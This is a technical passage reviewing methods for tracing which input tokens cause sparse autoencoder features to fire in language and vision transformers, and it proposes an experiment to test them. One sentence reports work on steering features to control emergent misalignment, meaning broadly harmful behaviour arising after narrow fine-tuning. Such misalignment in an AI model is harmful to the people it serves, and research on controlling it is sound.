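Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ is a constant. The formula is linear in $x_t$, so if $x_t$ is a sum of parts, the dot products of $w_i$ with those parts add up to $u_i(t) - b_i$. Explaining the feature therefore only requires dividing $x_t$ among the input tokens.

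With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the activation equals the pre-activation $u_i(t)$ whenever the feature fires. When the feature doesn't fire, the activation and its gradient are zero, but attributing the pre-activation can still identify the tokens that keep the feature below its threshold. In a TopK SAE, a token can also stop the feature from firing by strengthening competing features, and attributing $u_i(t)$ alone doesn't detect this.

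### Direct feature attribution

The division is simplest for an SAE that works on the output of an attention layer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this kind on several models, including every layer of GPT-2 Small. Each attention head $h$ computes a weighted sum of value vectors, $z^h_t = \sum_s A^h_{ts} v^h_s$. They joined the sums from all the heads in a layer end to end and trained the SAE on the result, before the layer multiplies it by $W_O$. The encoder direction therefore has a separate slice $w_{i,h}$ for each head:

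$$u_i(t) = b_i + \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot z^h_t$$

Replacing $z^h_t$ with the weighted sum and grouping the terms by position gives

$$u_i(t) = b_i + \sum_s \Bigl[\, \sum_h A^h_{ts}\; w_{i,h} \cdot v^h_s \Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the contribution of position $s$. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution by source position. The contributions add up exactly if the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ are treated as fixed, a simplification called frozen attention.

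A position contributes a lot only if some head attends to it and its value vector matches the feature. For example, the imaginary negative-judgement feature fires on the comma after "The soup was awful". Suppose one head at the comma gives "awful" an attention weight of 0.7 and "soup" a weight of 0.3, and the feature's dot products with their value vectors are 10 and 1. Then "awful" contributes 7 and "soup" contributes 0.3.

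A feature from layer 3 of GPT-2 Small shows how firing positions and source positions can differ. It fires on words that have appeared before, but the source position with the highest score is usually the earlier copy, which nearly always comes right after "and" or "or". In one passage, the feature fires on the name "Flores", and the top source is an earlier "Flores" in the phrase "and Flores drove to".

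However, the source position may not be the driving token. If the feature responds only to names that followed "and" or "or", then the conjunction is a driving token too. An earlier layer copied information about it into the vector at "Flores", so the score for "Flores" includes the influence of both words. Kissane and colleagues found related features in layers 5 and 6 and tested how much "and" matters when GPT-2 Small supplies the right name in the IOI task. They replaced "and" with "alongside" in a prompt, then inserted the resulting attention outputs of those layers into the original run. The model kept about 44% of its preference for the right name, measured against setting those outputs to zero. With five other replacements, it kept between 29% and 68%. The test measured the model's output rather than the layer-3 feature, but it confirms that the conjunction's influence can travel through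 the vectors of other words.

### Tracing the contributions back through earlier layers

Recursive direct feature attribution continues from the source position towards the input. A researcher chooses a source position $s$ with a high score. An SAE on the residual stream divides the vector $x_s$ into features and a reconstruction error, and each feature gets a share of the score. The researcher then repeats the calculation for one of these features. The feature's pre-activation is the sum of contributions from the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. The researcher divides an earlier attention layer's output into SAE features and starts the process again, with $s$ as the position to explain.

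Every layer also normalises its input by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The method holds this factor fixed, as it does the attention weights, so that each step remains a sum.

Kissane and colleagues applied the procedure to a layer-10 feature on the last token of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The scores by source position were 0.52 for "is", 0.31 for "friend", 0.11 for "Dave" and −0.27 for the opening marker, with the rest close to zero. The score for "Dave" omits its indirect contribution through "is". One of the residual-stream features at "is" draws on the attention output of layer 2, where an SAE feature fires on tokens that follow "Dave".

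The example shows a route but not how much of the activation came through it. The traced residual-stream feature accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52 at "is". Reconstruction error accounts for 0.13, more than any single feature. The largest contribution to the traced feature comes from the MLP in layer 5, where the trace stops.

It has to stop because an MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, two tokens each add 2 to the total, and a constant subtracts 3. With both tokens, the total is 1 and the output is 1. With only one, the total is −1 and the output is 0. The output depends on the two tokens together, so addition doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to each.

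### Getting past the MLP layers

Local linearisation replaces the MLP with its gradient at the current input. In the example, the neuron's output rises by 1 for each unit of input, so each token scores 2 and the constant accounts for −3. These sum to the neuron's output of 1, but each score overstates the effect of removing that token, which lowers the output by 1 rather than 2. If a third token subtracts 2 and switches the neuron off, the gradient is zero and every token scores zero, including the one that switched it off. A linear approximation through many layers can accumulate such errors.

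Integrated gradients avoids some of these problems. For the neuron with two tokens and a baseline of zero, the neuron is active for only the last quarter of the path from the baseline to the real input. Each token therefore gets a quarter of 2, or 0.5, and the scores add up to the output of 1. *AD-KD* (2023) describes the method for a general function of the input embeddings, so it can be applied to $u_i(t)$ instead of the model's output. The method also doesn't require frozen attention, because the gradient can pass through the attention weights.

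Attributing the pre-activation rather than the activation matters even more here if the SAE uses JumpReLU. As the input moves along the path, the activation jumps from zero to the threshold at a single point, and the gradient doesn't capture the jump. Scores for the activation would therefore violate completeness, because their sum would fall short of the total change by the value of the threshold.

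Choosing a baseline remains a problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients on a model trained to fill in masked tokens, where the mask embedding is a natural baseline because the model learned to treat it as missing information. The paper points out that models trained to predict the next token have no equivalent. They never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as a missing word, so the feature's value on such a baseline may mean little.

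Other gradient formulas work too. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* applies six attribution methods to each of two steps, from the SAE features back to the model's internal vector and from that vector back to the input embeddings.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a sparse network that replaces the MLP. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that uses transcoders to trace features in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

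The software freezes the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The pre-activation of each transcoder feature is then a linear function of the input embeddings, the earlier transcoder features and the transcoder errors, so a single backward pass from the feature gives the exact direct contribution of each term within the frozen model. Repeating the pass for other features produces an attribution graph whose nodes are input tokens, features, errors and outputs, and whose links are weighted by direct contribution.

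A token's direct contribution to a feature omits what it contributes through intermediate features. To get each token's total contribution, one can work backwards through the graph, dividing each intermediate feature's contribution among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it. A token that directly supplies half of an intermediate feature's activation would get half of that feature's contribution. Any share that leads to an error node can't be traced to a token.

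Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph can miss important mechanisms when a large share of it comes from error nodes. The graph's feature nodes are transcoder features, which generally differ from the features of an SAE on the residual stream. In principle, a researcher can add an SAE feature as the graph's final target, because the feature's pre-activation is linear in the residual stream and the frozen model is linear up to that point.

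### Dividing the activation with DePass

DePass doesn't need a transcoder, because it already divides every vector among the input tokens. Write $x_{t,m}$ for the part of the vector at position $t$ that belongs to token $m$, which starts as the token's embedding if $t = m$ and as zero otherwise. Leaving out the normalisation factors, which DePass also freezes, each attention layer updates the parts by

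$$\tilde{x}_{t,m} = x_{t,m} + \sum_h \sum_s A^h_{ts}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_{s,m}$$

In the MLPs, the softmax rule gives token $m$ the following share of the output of neuron $k$, whose input direction is $f_k$:

$$\alpha_{t,m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k \cdot \tilde{x}_{t,m})}{\sum_{m'} \exp(f_k \cdot \tilde{x}_{t,m'})}$$

If $n_k(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $g_k$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, token $m$ receives $\alpha_{t,m,k}\, n_k(t)\, g_k$. At every layer the parts still add up to the model's real vector, so at the layer of the SAE

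$$u_i(t) = b_i + \sum_m w_i \cdot x_{t,m}$$

and each term in the sum is one token's contribution to the feature.

The softmax rule gives plausible answers when all the tokens push a neuron in the same direction. In the example with two equal tokens, each gets half of the output, as with integrated gradients. The rule does worse when tokens oppose each other. Suppose one token adds 5 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2, so the output is 3. The second token's share is about 0.1%, which gives it a score of about +0.003, although the output would have been 5 without it. DePass therefore treats much of the suppression inside MLPs as a small positive contribution. Scores can still be negative for other reasons, such as when a value vector points away from the feature's encoder direction.

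Hong and colleagues tested DePass on a direction that resembles an SAE feature. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors, to detect untruthful text. They then gave models questions preceded by a false statement and tried two ways of choosing which tokens to remove. The first selects the tokens at which the probe detects untruthfulness, which correspond to firing positions. The second uses DePass to select the tokens that contribute most to the probe's readings, which correspond to driving tokens. They removed the same number of tokens from each prompt with both methods.

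On the CounterFact dataset, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of questions correctly without the false statement and 10.2% with it. Removing the firing tokens raised accuracy to 25.7%, and removing the driving tokens raised it to 43.1%. Across six models and two datasets, removing the driving tokens worked better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA.

This result is good evidence that tracing a direction back to the input can find more useful tokens than looking at where the direction fires. It is weaker evidence that the individual scores are correct, because the test measured answer accuracy rather than the change in the probe. Removing part of a false statement might help the model whether or not the probe depended on those words.

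### The climate feature in Llama-3.1-8B

Hong and colleagues also applied DePass to SAE features. One of their examples is a feature in layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, labeled "climate change and its associated impacts". The prompt begins "In exploring the relationship between climate change and urban planning" and later mentions "environmental considerations". The feature fires on "climate", "change" and "environmental".

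The feature's activation at "change" is 15.69. DePass attributes 16.50 to "climate" and only 0.56 to "change" itself. "Climate" contributes more than the whole activation because other tokens have negative scores, including −1.91 for "In". At "environmental", 21 positions after "climate", the activation is 7.47, with "climate" contributing 9.44 and "environmental" contributing −0.66. According to DePass, the feature is still responding to "climate" there, although a reader who saw it highlighted on "environmental" would probably assume that this word had activated it.

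The other two examples are a feature for simplicity, in a sentence about "a simple yet trendy breakfast option", and a feature for economic topics, in a passage that mentions "economics" and then "economic theory and". The table covers all seven positions analysed. A dash means the published scores don't include the token's own contribution.

| Feature | Fires on | Activation | From that token itself | Largest contribution from another token |
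|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | climate | 35.25 | 26.88 | In: 3.08 |
| Climate change | change | 15.69 | 0.56 | climate: 16.50 |
| Climate change | environmental | 7.47 | −0.66 | climate: 9.44 |
| Simplicity | yet | 7.41 | 1.20 | simple: 5.84 |
| Simplicity | comma after "option" | 3.53 | – | simple: 1.70 |
| Economic topics | economic | 15.06 | 4.91 | economics: 5.94 |
| Economic topics | and | 7.34 | – | economics: 4.75 |

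Which input tokens make a given feature fire depends on the position. At "climate", the climate feature depends mostly on that token, while at "change" and "environmental" it depends on an earlier one. At "economic", the feature for economic topics depends substantially on both that word and the earlier "economics".

Hong and colleagues present these three selected case studies as illustrations of what DePass can do, not as a test over many features. They don't report removing "climate" to see whether the feature stopped firing. The small scores deserve particular caution because they could come from the softmax rule rather than the model. For example, it's hard to see why "In" should add 3.08 to a climate feature at "climate" and subtract 1.91 from it at "change". The large scores for "climate" are more believable, but they still depend on frozen attention.

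### What frozen attention leaves out

Like CP-LRP, methods that freeze attention give a token no credit for directing a head's attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a case where this omission hides the main cause. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then repeated it with red. With "yellow", a feature for plausible properties fires, and with "red", a feature for discordant statements fires instead. Both features receive strong contributions from "banana", and no difference in the contributing features between the two prompts explains the different results.

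Different attention heads carry the information in the two prompts. One group attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match ("yellow"), and another group does so when they conflict ("red"). The colour word therefore helps determine which feature fires by directing attention. A method that freezes attention patterns can attribute most of the feature's activation to "banana" in both prompts and miss the role of the colour word.

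Query-key attribution explains where a head attends. The head multiplies the vector at position $t$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each position $s$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the attention score, and a softmax turns the scores for all positions into the weights $A_{ts}$. If an SAE divides both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

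$$S_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j) + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms contain the biases and reconstruction errors. Liu and Deng derive a similar formula and separate the part that depends on the text from the part that doesn't. The dot product $(W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$ depends only on the weights, so it shows which pairs of features could attract attention in any prompt. The activations $a_i(t)$ and $a_j(s)$ determine how much each pair matters in a given prompt.

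In the banana example, pairs of yellow and banana features raise the scores of the heads that detect a match and lower the scores of those that detect a conflict. Pairs of red and banana features do the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from one group of heads to the other, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This intervention supports the explanation much more strongly than the scores alone do.

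Another of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". A graph with frozen attention traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". Query-key attribution also finds that a feature on that token, for the name of an aunt or uncle, attracts attention from the second "Aunt". When they suppressed this feature in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted other names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but less than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect this is because later heads otherwise compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

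Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each attention head contributes to the link between two features. The number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, so they use an SAE at every layer and link only features in adjacent layers. This makes the links through MLPs nonlinear, although they would be linear with transcoders.

A few pairs of features can explain much of an attention score. Kissane and colleagues examined one route by which GPT-2 Small attends to a name in the IOI task. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, and terms involving reconstruction error explained about 15%. This is a good result, but it covers one well-studied behaviour, and other heads may not be as simple. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures the unexplained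 part directly by dividing each query into two known groups of features and a remainder. If the two groups overlap, their shares depend on which one the calculation removes first.

Other work combines the query-key part with the information the head copies. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules of the form "this feature fires when one feature is active at the current position and another at an earlier one". For each attention-output feature, the method selects the 100 earlier-position features whose value vectors match it best, then the 100 current-position features that attend most strongly to each. It ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by their estimated effect on the feature over a set of texts. Each rule identifies both the source of the information and why the head attended to it.

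Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues report in *Feature-Resolved Attention* that steering features in the query-key part gave close to 40% more control over emergent misalignment than conventional steering did. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. If the result holds in other settings, the query-key part, which frozen attention omits, can help control a model as well as explain it.

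Query-key attribution still doesn't produce a single list of the tokens that make a feature fire. It explains the scores before the softmax, but a position's final weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because the other tokens in the sentence score low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of the competing positions but have no automatic way to identify the important ones. Finding the tokens that make the query and key features fire also requires further tracing.

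A token that scores near zero under DePass but high under integrated gradients that pass through the attention weights may affect the feature by directing attention. The two methods also treat MLPs differently, so comparing them can suggest tokens to test but can't show that attention explains the difference.

### Deleting the named tokens

Each method's result implies a prediction that researchers can test with a few more runs of the model. If the DePass scores for the climate feature described the effect of removing "climate", the pre-activation would fall from 15.69 to −0.81 at "change" and from 7.47 to −1.97 at "environmental", and the feature would stop firing at both tokens.

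The test is to remove "climate", find "change" and "environmental" in the new text, and recompute $u_i$ at each. Replacing "climate" with a word of the same number of tokens, such as "traffic", keeps every other token in its place and the sentence grammatical. A replacement word has its own effects, so the researcher should try several. Running the same test on words with low scores, such as "research" or "planning", shows how much the feature changes when any word changes. The pre-activation is again the better measure, because the activation cannot fall below zero, which hides the size of a large drop.

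If replacing "climate" stops the feature from firing at "environmental" but replacing "research" does not, then "climate" is a driving token there. If the feature keeps firing without "climate", "environmental" may be enough to activate it once the attention weights change. In that case, DePass could have described the original run reasonably well but failed to predict the effect of an edit. A large drop in the feature's activation after replacing a low-scoring word would suggest that the method missed a driving token, possibly one that directs attention. When two words may be redundant, like "economics" and "economic", the researcher should also replace both together.

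## Checking whether a feature fires on the tokens that cause it to fire

Highlighted text is easy to interpret if each feature responds to the token it fires on. In the notation above, this means position $t$ is in $D_i(t)$, its own set of driving tokens, and accounts for most of the activation. No large study appears to have measured how often this is true in a language model. Smaller experiments have tested parts of the question by giving a model single tokens, inserting tokens into unrelated text, and tracing features in an image model.

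### Giving the model a single token

Dooms and Wilhelm (*Tokenized SAEs*, 2025) ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model with only the beginning-of-sequence token before it. The vector at the token's position then can't contain information about any other word, so a feature that fires there must be responding to that token.

Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of features in a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small responded to at least one token without any context. They also predicted which tokens would activate each feature. The prediction matched the most activating token for 39% of features and at least one activating token for 66%. These two percentages appear to be shares of the 76%. If so, the prediction matched the most activating token for about 30% of all features in the layer.

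Dooms and Wilhelm think the SAE's training data explains these features. Some short phrases are over a million times more common than others, so an SAE can reduce its total error by dedicating features to the common ones. Reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens. Nearby words also determine much of the vector the SAE receives. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens of a passage generally produce a vector close to the one the full passage produces.

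They also labelled 21 of the layer-8 features by hand. Thirteen respond to one token or a set of similar tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Another fires on the token after the word that triggers it, which is "sorry" or "apologize". A minority of the layer's features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

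*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes a similar test in longer passages. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected up to 100 features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each feature, they ranked tokens by average activation, then inserted three of the top ten into 64-token passages of ordinary text.

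They tried eight ways of inserting tokens. Some put the three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or swapped them for random words. Others inserted two common pairs of tokens, one sequence of three, or a token with the words that usually precede it. For each feature, the researchers compared 500 edited passages with 500 unedited ones:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

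Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, so $d$ measures the increase relative to the normal variation between passages. The method with the largest effect determined the feature's class. If the effect was statistically significant, the feature was token-driven for $d$ of at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5. All other features were context-dependent.

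The share of context-dependent features varied widely.

| Model | Layer | Context-dependent, s1K (hard maths problems) | Context-dependent, General Inquiry (varied questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 21% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 55% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 25% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 10% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 10% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 11% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 23% | 41% |
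| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 17% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 54% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 44% | 57% |

In most of these settings, inserting a few tokens raised the activation of most features. But a significant increase can still leave a feature well below its usual level. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on s1K, insertion raised the median activation from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text. The means were much closer, at 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 on reasoning text.

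The researchers recorded only a feature's highest activation in the passage, so the test doesn't show where the feature fired. If inserting "wait" made a feature fire on the next comma, the feature would still count as token-driven. Choosing the best of eight methods also makes the effects look larger, and comparing against unedited passages doesn't control for the disruption that inserting any three tokens could cause.

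In the same Gemma-3-12B setting, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. Tokens there have almost no text before them, so this version closely resembles the single-token test.

The researchers next examined 248 of the context-dependent features from the Gemma-3 and DeepSeek models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, examples of each feature's activations and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

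None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Most appeared to respond to phrasing, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". According to Gemini, one feature in Gemma-3-4B detects the word "to" when it expresses purpose or necessity, as in "need to". It fires on "to" but also depends on the surrounding words, so the "context-dependent" class can include features that depend on a neighbouring word as well as ones that depend on a distant passage.

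### Sufficient tokens and usual causes

A token can be sufficient to activate a feature, without help from the surrounding text, and still not be the usual cause of its firing. Suppose a feature for bad food fires whenever "inedible" appears, and also on commas that follow phrases such as "the soup was awful". If "inedible" is rare, it might account for only 50 of every 1,000 firings, even though it passes the single-token test every time.

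Even if a token is enough to make a feature fire on its own, another word may be the cause in a longer passage, because attention heads can bring in information from many other words. For example, DePass traced a climate feature's activation on "environmental" back to "climate", but the feature might still fire on "environmental" alone.

A feature can also fail a single-token test even if the token it fires on matters. The "to" feature might not respond to "to" alone, but replacing "to" in "I need to check" might still stop it from firing. Failing the test shows only that the feature needs context. To find what usually makes a feature fire, researchers have to edit passages in which it fires naturally.

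### Tracing features in an image model

The most direct comparison of where features fire with what causes them to fire comes from vision. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied CLIP-ViT-L/14, a transformer that turns images into vectors that can be matched with captions. The model divides each image into patches, which play the same role as tokens in text. Attention lets any patch receive information from any other. The model also has a class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image but doesn't correspond to any part of it.

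Han and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer, then used attribution to find the input tokens, here image patches, that caused a feature to fire. They compared ranking patches by their attribution scores for the feature with ranking them by the feature's activation at each patch, which shows where it fires. To test each ranking, they started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of importance. A better ranking restores the feature's activation sooner.

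Ranking by attribution restored the activation much better across layers, and AttnLRP did best among the attribution methods. Attribution had a modest advantage even for features that fired near the relevant part of the image, so an average advantage on this test doesn't measure how many features fire away from their causes.

Han and colleagues manually inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted a feature as non-local if the patches where it was most active didn't match the patches identified by attribution. Non-local features were most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14% of the sample. One feature, labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, while the patches identified by attribution showed spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

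The 14% figure is a rough estimate. With 100 features, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding whether two patterns match is subjective. The first 100 features may not be typical either, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and the smaller dictionaries tend to hold more general features. If they took the features in dictionary order, the features in their sample were probably more general than those in a random sample would be.

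Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) extended their earlier work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, using the same model and type of SAE. They found that attribution generally restored activations better than firing positions did. AttnLRP again did best, with integrated gradients close behind. One layer-22 feature seems to represent the number three. Its most active patches look arbitrary, but attribution highlights three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

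Kim and colleagues also found a class-token feature for green images. Since the class token has no location in the image, highlighting where this feature fires doesn't show which parts of the image cause it to fire. Attribution traced it to green regions across the scene. The paper bases its account of non-local features on selected examples like these and doesn't update the 14% estimate.

These results are good evidence that firing positions can be misleading in a transformer, but the percentage may differ for text. In most language models, a feature can't fire on a token that comes before its cause. A word also has a definite identity that an SAE can represent with its own feature, whereas a patch of floor may contain little to represent. Han and colleagues suggest applying their method to language models.

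Some findings suggest where in a text a feature might fire on different tokens from those that cause it to fire. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite evidence that full stops carry a summary of the preceding sentence and that the last token of a name holds information about the whole name. Features could therefore fire on these tokens because of earlier ones, as with the commas that store sentiment.

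### How layer depth changes the pattern

By the deeper layers, attention has had more opportunities to move information between tokens, so we might expect features there to fire further from the tokens that cause them to fire. Han and colleagues' counts support this for images. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, where all the ones they found were class-token features, and became much more common in later layers.

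Some evidence points to the same change in language models. Dooms and Wilhelm took the passage that most strongly activated each feature in GPT-2 Small and cut it off after the firing token. They ran the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on until the feature fired. At layer 5, the features needed only a few tokens, while at layer 10 some needed more. They also observed that single tokens account for more features in early layers and pairs of tokens for more in later ones. If a feature needs a longer passage to fire, earlier tokens contribute, though the firing token may still be essential.

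Other measurements don't show a steady change with depth. In the table above, context-dependent features are most common at the middle of the three layers in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-4B, they are almost equally common at every depth on s1K and become slightly more common with depth on General Inquiry. These features were chosen for their association with reasoning, so they may not be typical of their layers.

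In the token-injection study, the share of a Gemma-3-4B feature's activation on its top 30 tokens was lower in the middle layers than in early and late ones. One possible reason is that late layers specialise in predicting the next token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related change among features that fire very often. These features tend to track the text's structure in early layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the model's output in the last layers.

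But even a feature that fires mostly on a few tokens can depend on earlier words, as the apostrophe features described above do. A late-layer feature that makes "Paris" more likely could fire mostly on "is" but depend on "France" earlier in the sentence.

### How the type of SAE changes the pattern

The proportion of single-token features depends on the SAE as well as the language model. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each feature responds to fewer tokens as an SAE gets larger. They also designed a tokenized SAE, which stores a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary and adds it to the reconstruction:

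$$\hat{x}_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i a_i(t)\, d_i + L(w_t)$$

A tokenized SAE stores a vector $L(w_t)$ for the token $w_t$ at position $t$. Since this vector already represents the token, the features can represent other information. In one set of tokenized SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token.

The remaining features often depend on context close to the firing position. One fires on the colon in a time such as "10:", and another on commas inside parentheses. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for complex meanings. The average was 1.7 for a TopK SAE and 3.0 for its tokenized version, but they warn that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

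SAEs can also learn features that stay active for different lengths of time. A feature that stays active after the relevant word has passed will fire on tokens that didn't cause it to fire. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a persistence coefficient, which is higher for longer timescales. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was 0.151 and the 95th percentile was 0.502 after training on 512-token passages. Training on 32-token passages gave similar values, 0.122 and 0.394. Most features thus had fairly short timescales, and a minority had longer ones.

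However, longer-lasting features don't necessarily fire on unbroken runs of tokens. Der and colleagues note that features for broad concepts in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions. They instead train an SAE on the average vector across a whole conversation turn, which weakens details specific to one token and preserves information shared across many.

Such a feature has one activation for the whole turn and no firing position within it. Its pre-activation can still be divided among the turn's positions, because the encoder is linear:

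$$u_i(\bar{x}) = b_i + \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} w_i \cdot x_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of positions in the turn and $\bar{x}$ is their average vector. Each term in the sum is one position's direct contribution. Finding the tokens that cause the feature to fire requires tracing each $x_t$ back to the input, as with an ordinary SAE.

In one example from Der and colleagues, a model incorrectly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. Turn-averaged features indicate that the answer is incorrect, while the most active features of an ordinary SAE relate to digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often averaging helps.

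In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several SAEs trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B with the same text and number of features. One of these, the Mean-Chunk SAE, reconstructs the average vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from each SAE and counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation couldn't explain. Of the features tested, 34.8% were high-level in the Mean-Chunk SAE, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE.

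They also tested whether features could detect backtracking, in which a person or model abandons one plan and tries another. They chose one feature from each SAE, then rewrote unseen passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected it in less than 5%. In a separate test, the Mean-Chunk feature mostly stayed inactive when cue words appeared without backtracking.

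This result suggests that the token-level features depended on the cue words. Removing a word is more informative than inserting one, because it tests whether the feature still fires without it. But a rewritten passage also differs in other ways, and the result comes from only one selected feature per SAE. Wang and colleagues measured detection across whole passages, so they don't show whether the features fired on the cue words themselves.

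For chunk-level and turn-averaged SAEs, asking whether a feature fires on a high-attribution token makes little sense, because the feature fires on a whole chunk or turn, which will usually contain some important tokens. Identifying which tokens the feature depends on requires measuring how much each one drives its activation.

### A test for language models

A decisive test would begin with a random sample of features from early, middle and late layers, because the features in the studies above were often selected for a particular property. For each feature, the researcher would collect natural passages in which it fires, including weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. The next step is to change the firing token and its context separately, which requires four versions of each passage:

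- the original, with pre-activation $u_{11}$
- the same context with a different token at the firing position, $u_{01}$
- the same token in a different context, $u_{10}$
- a different token in a different context, $u_{00}$

The replacement token should fit the sentence but differ in meaning, since replacing "awful" with "terrible" might change nothing. To replace the context, the researcher can use natural passages that contain the original token at the same position.

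The firing token's contribution is its average effect across the two contexts:

$$\phi_{\text{own}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(u_{11} - u_{01}) + (u_{10} - u_{00})\bigr]$$

The context's contribution is its average effect across the two tokens:

$$\phi_{\text{context}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(u_{11} - u_{10}) + (u_{01} - u_{00})\bigr]$$

These are Shapley values for two inputs, so they add up to $u_{11} - u_{00}$. Suppose $u_{11} = 8$, $u_{01} = 7$, $u_{10} = 2$ and $u_{00} = 0$. Then the firing token contributes 1.5 and the context contributes 6.5, so most of the activation comes from the context, even though the token alone can raise the pre-activation to 2.

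The researcher should also record whether the feature still fires after each replacement, because the averages can hide cases where the feature needs both or where either is enough.

| With the token replaced | With the context replaced | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops firing | Still fires | The firing token is the cause |
| Still fires | Stops firing | The context is the cause |
| Stops firing | Stops firing | The feature needs both |
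| Still fires | Still fires | Either is enough |

When the context matters, attribution can suggest which earlier tokens to examine, for instance with the two-step method in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*. The researcher could then adapt Han and colleagues' insertion test, starting with the different token in a different context and restoring the original tokens one at a time. One run would restore them in order of attribution, another in order of the feature's activations, and a third in random order as a baseline. If the attribution order consistently restored $u_i(t)$ with fewer tokens, the positions where the feature fires would be a worse guide to its causes than attribution.

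A study of 1,000 features with 20 firings each would have 20,000 passages. With five replacements for each of the three edited versions, the first stage would take 320,000 model runs on short texts. The results should include the full distribution for each feature as well as an overall percentage, because the tokens that drive a feature can vary with position.

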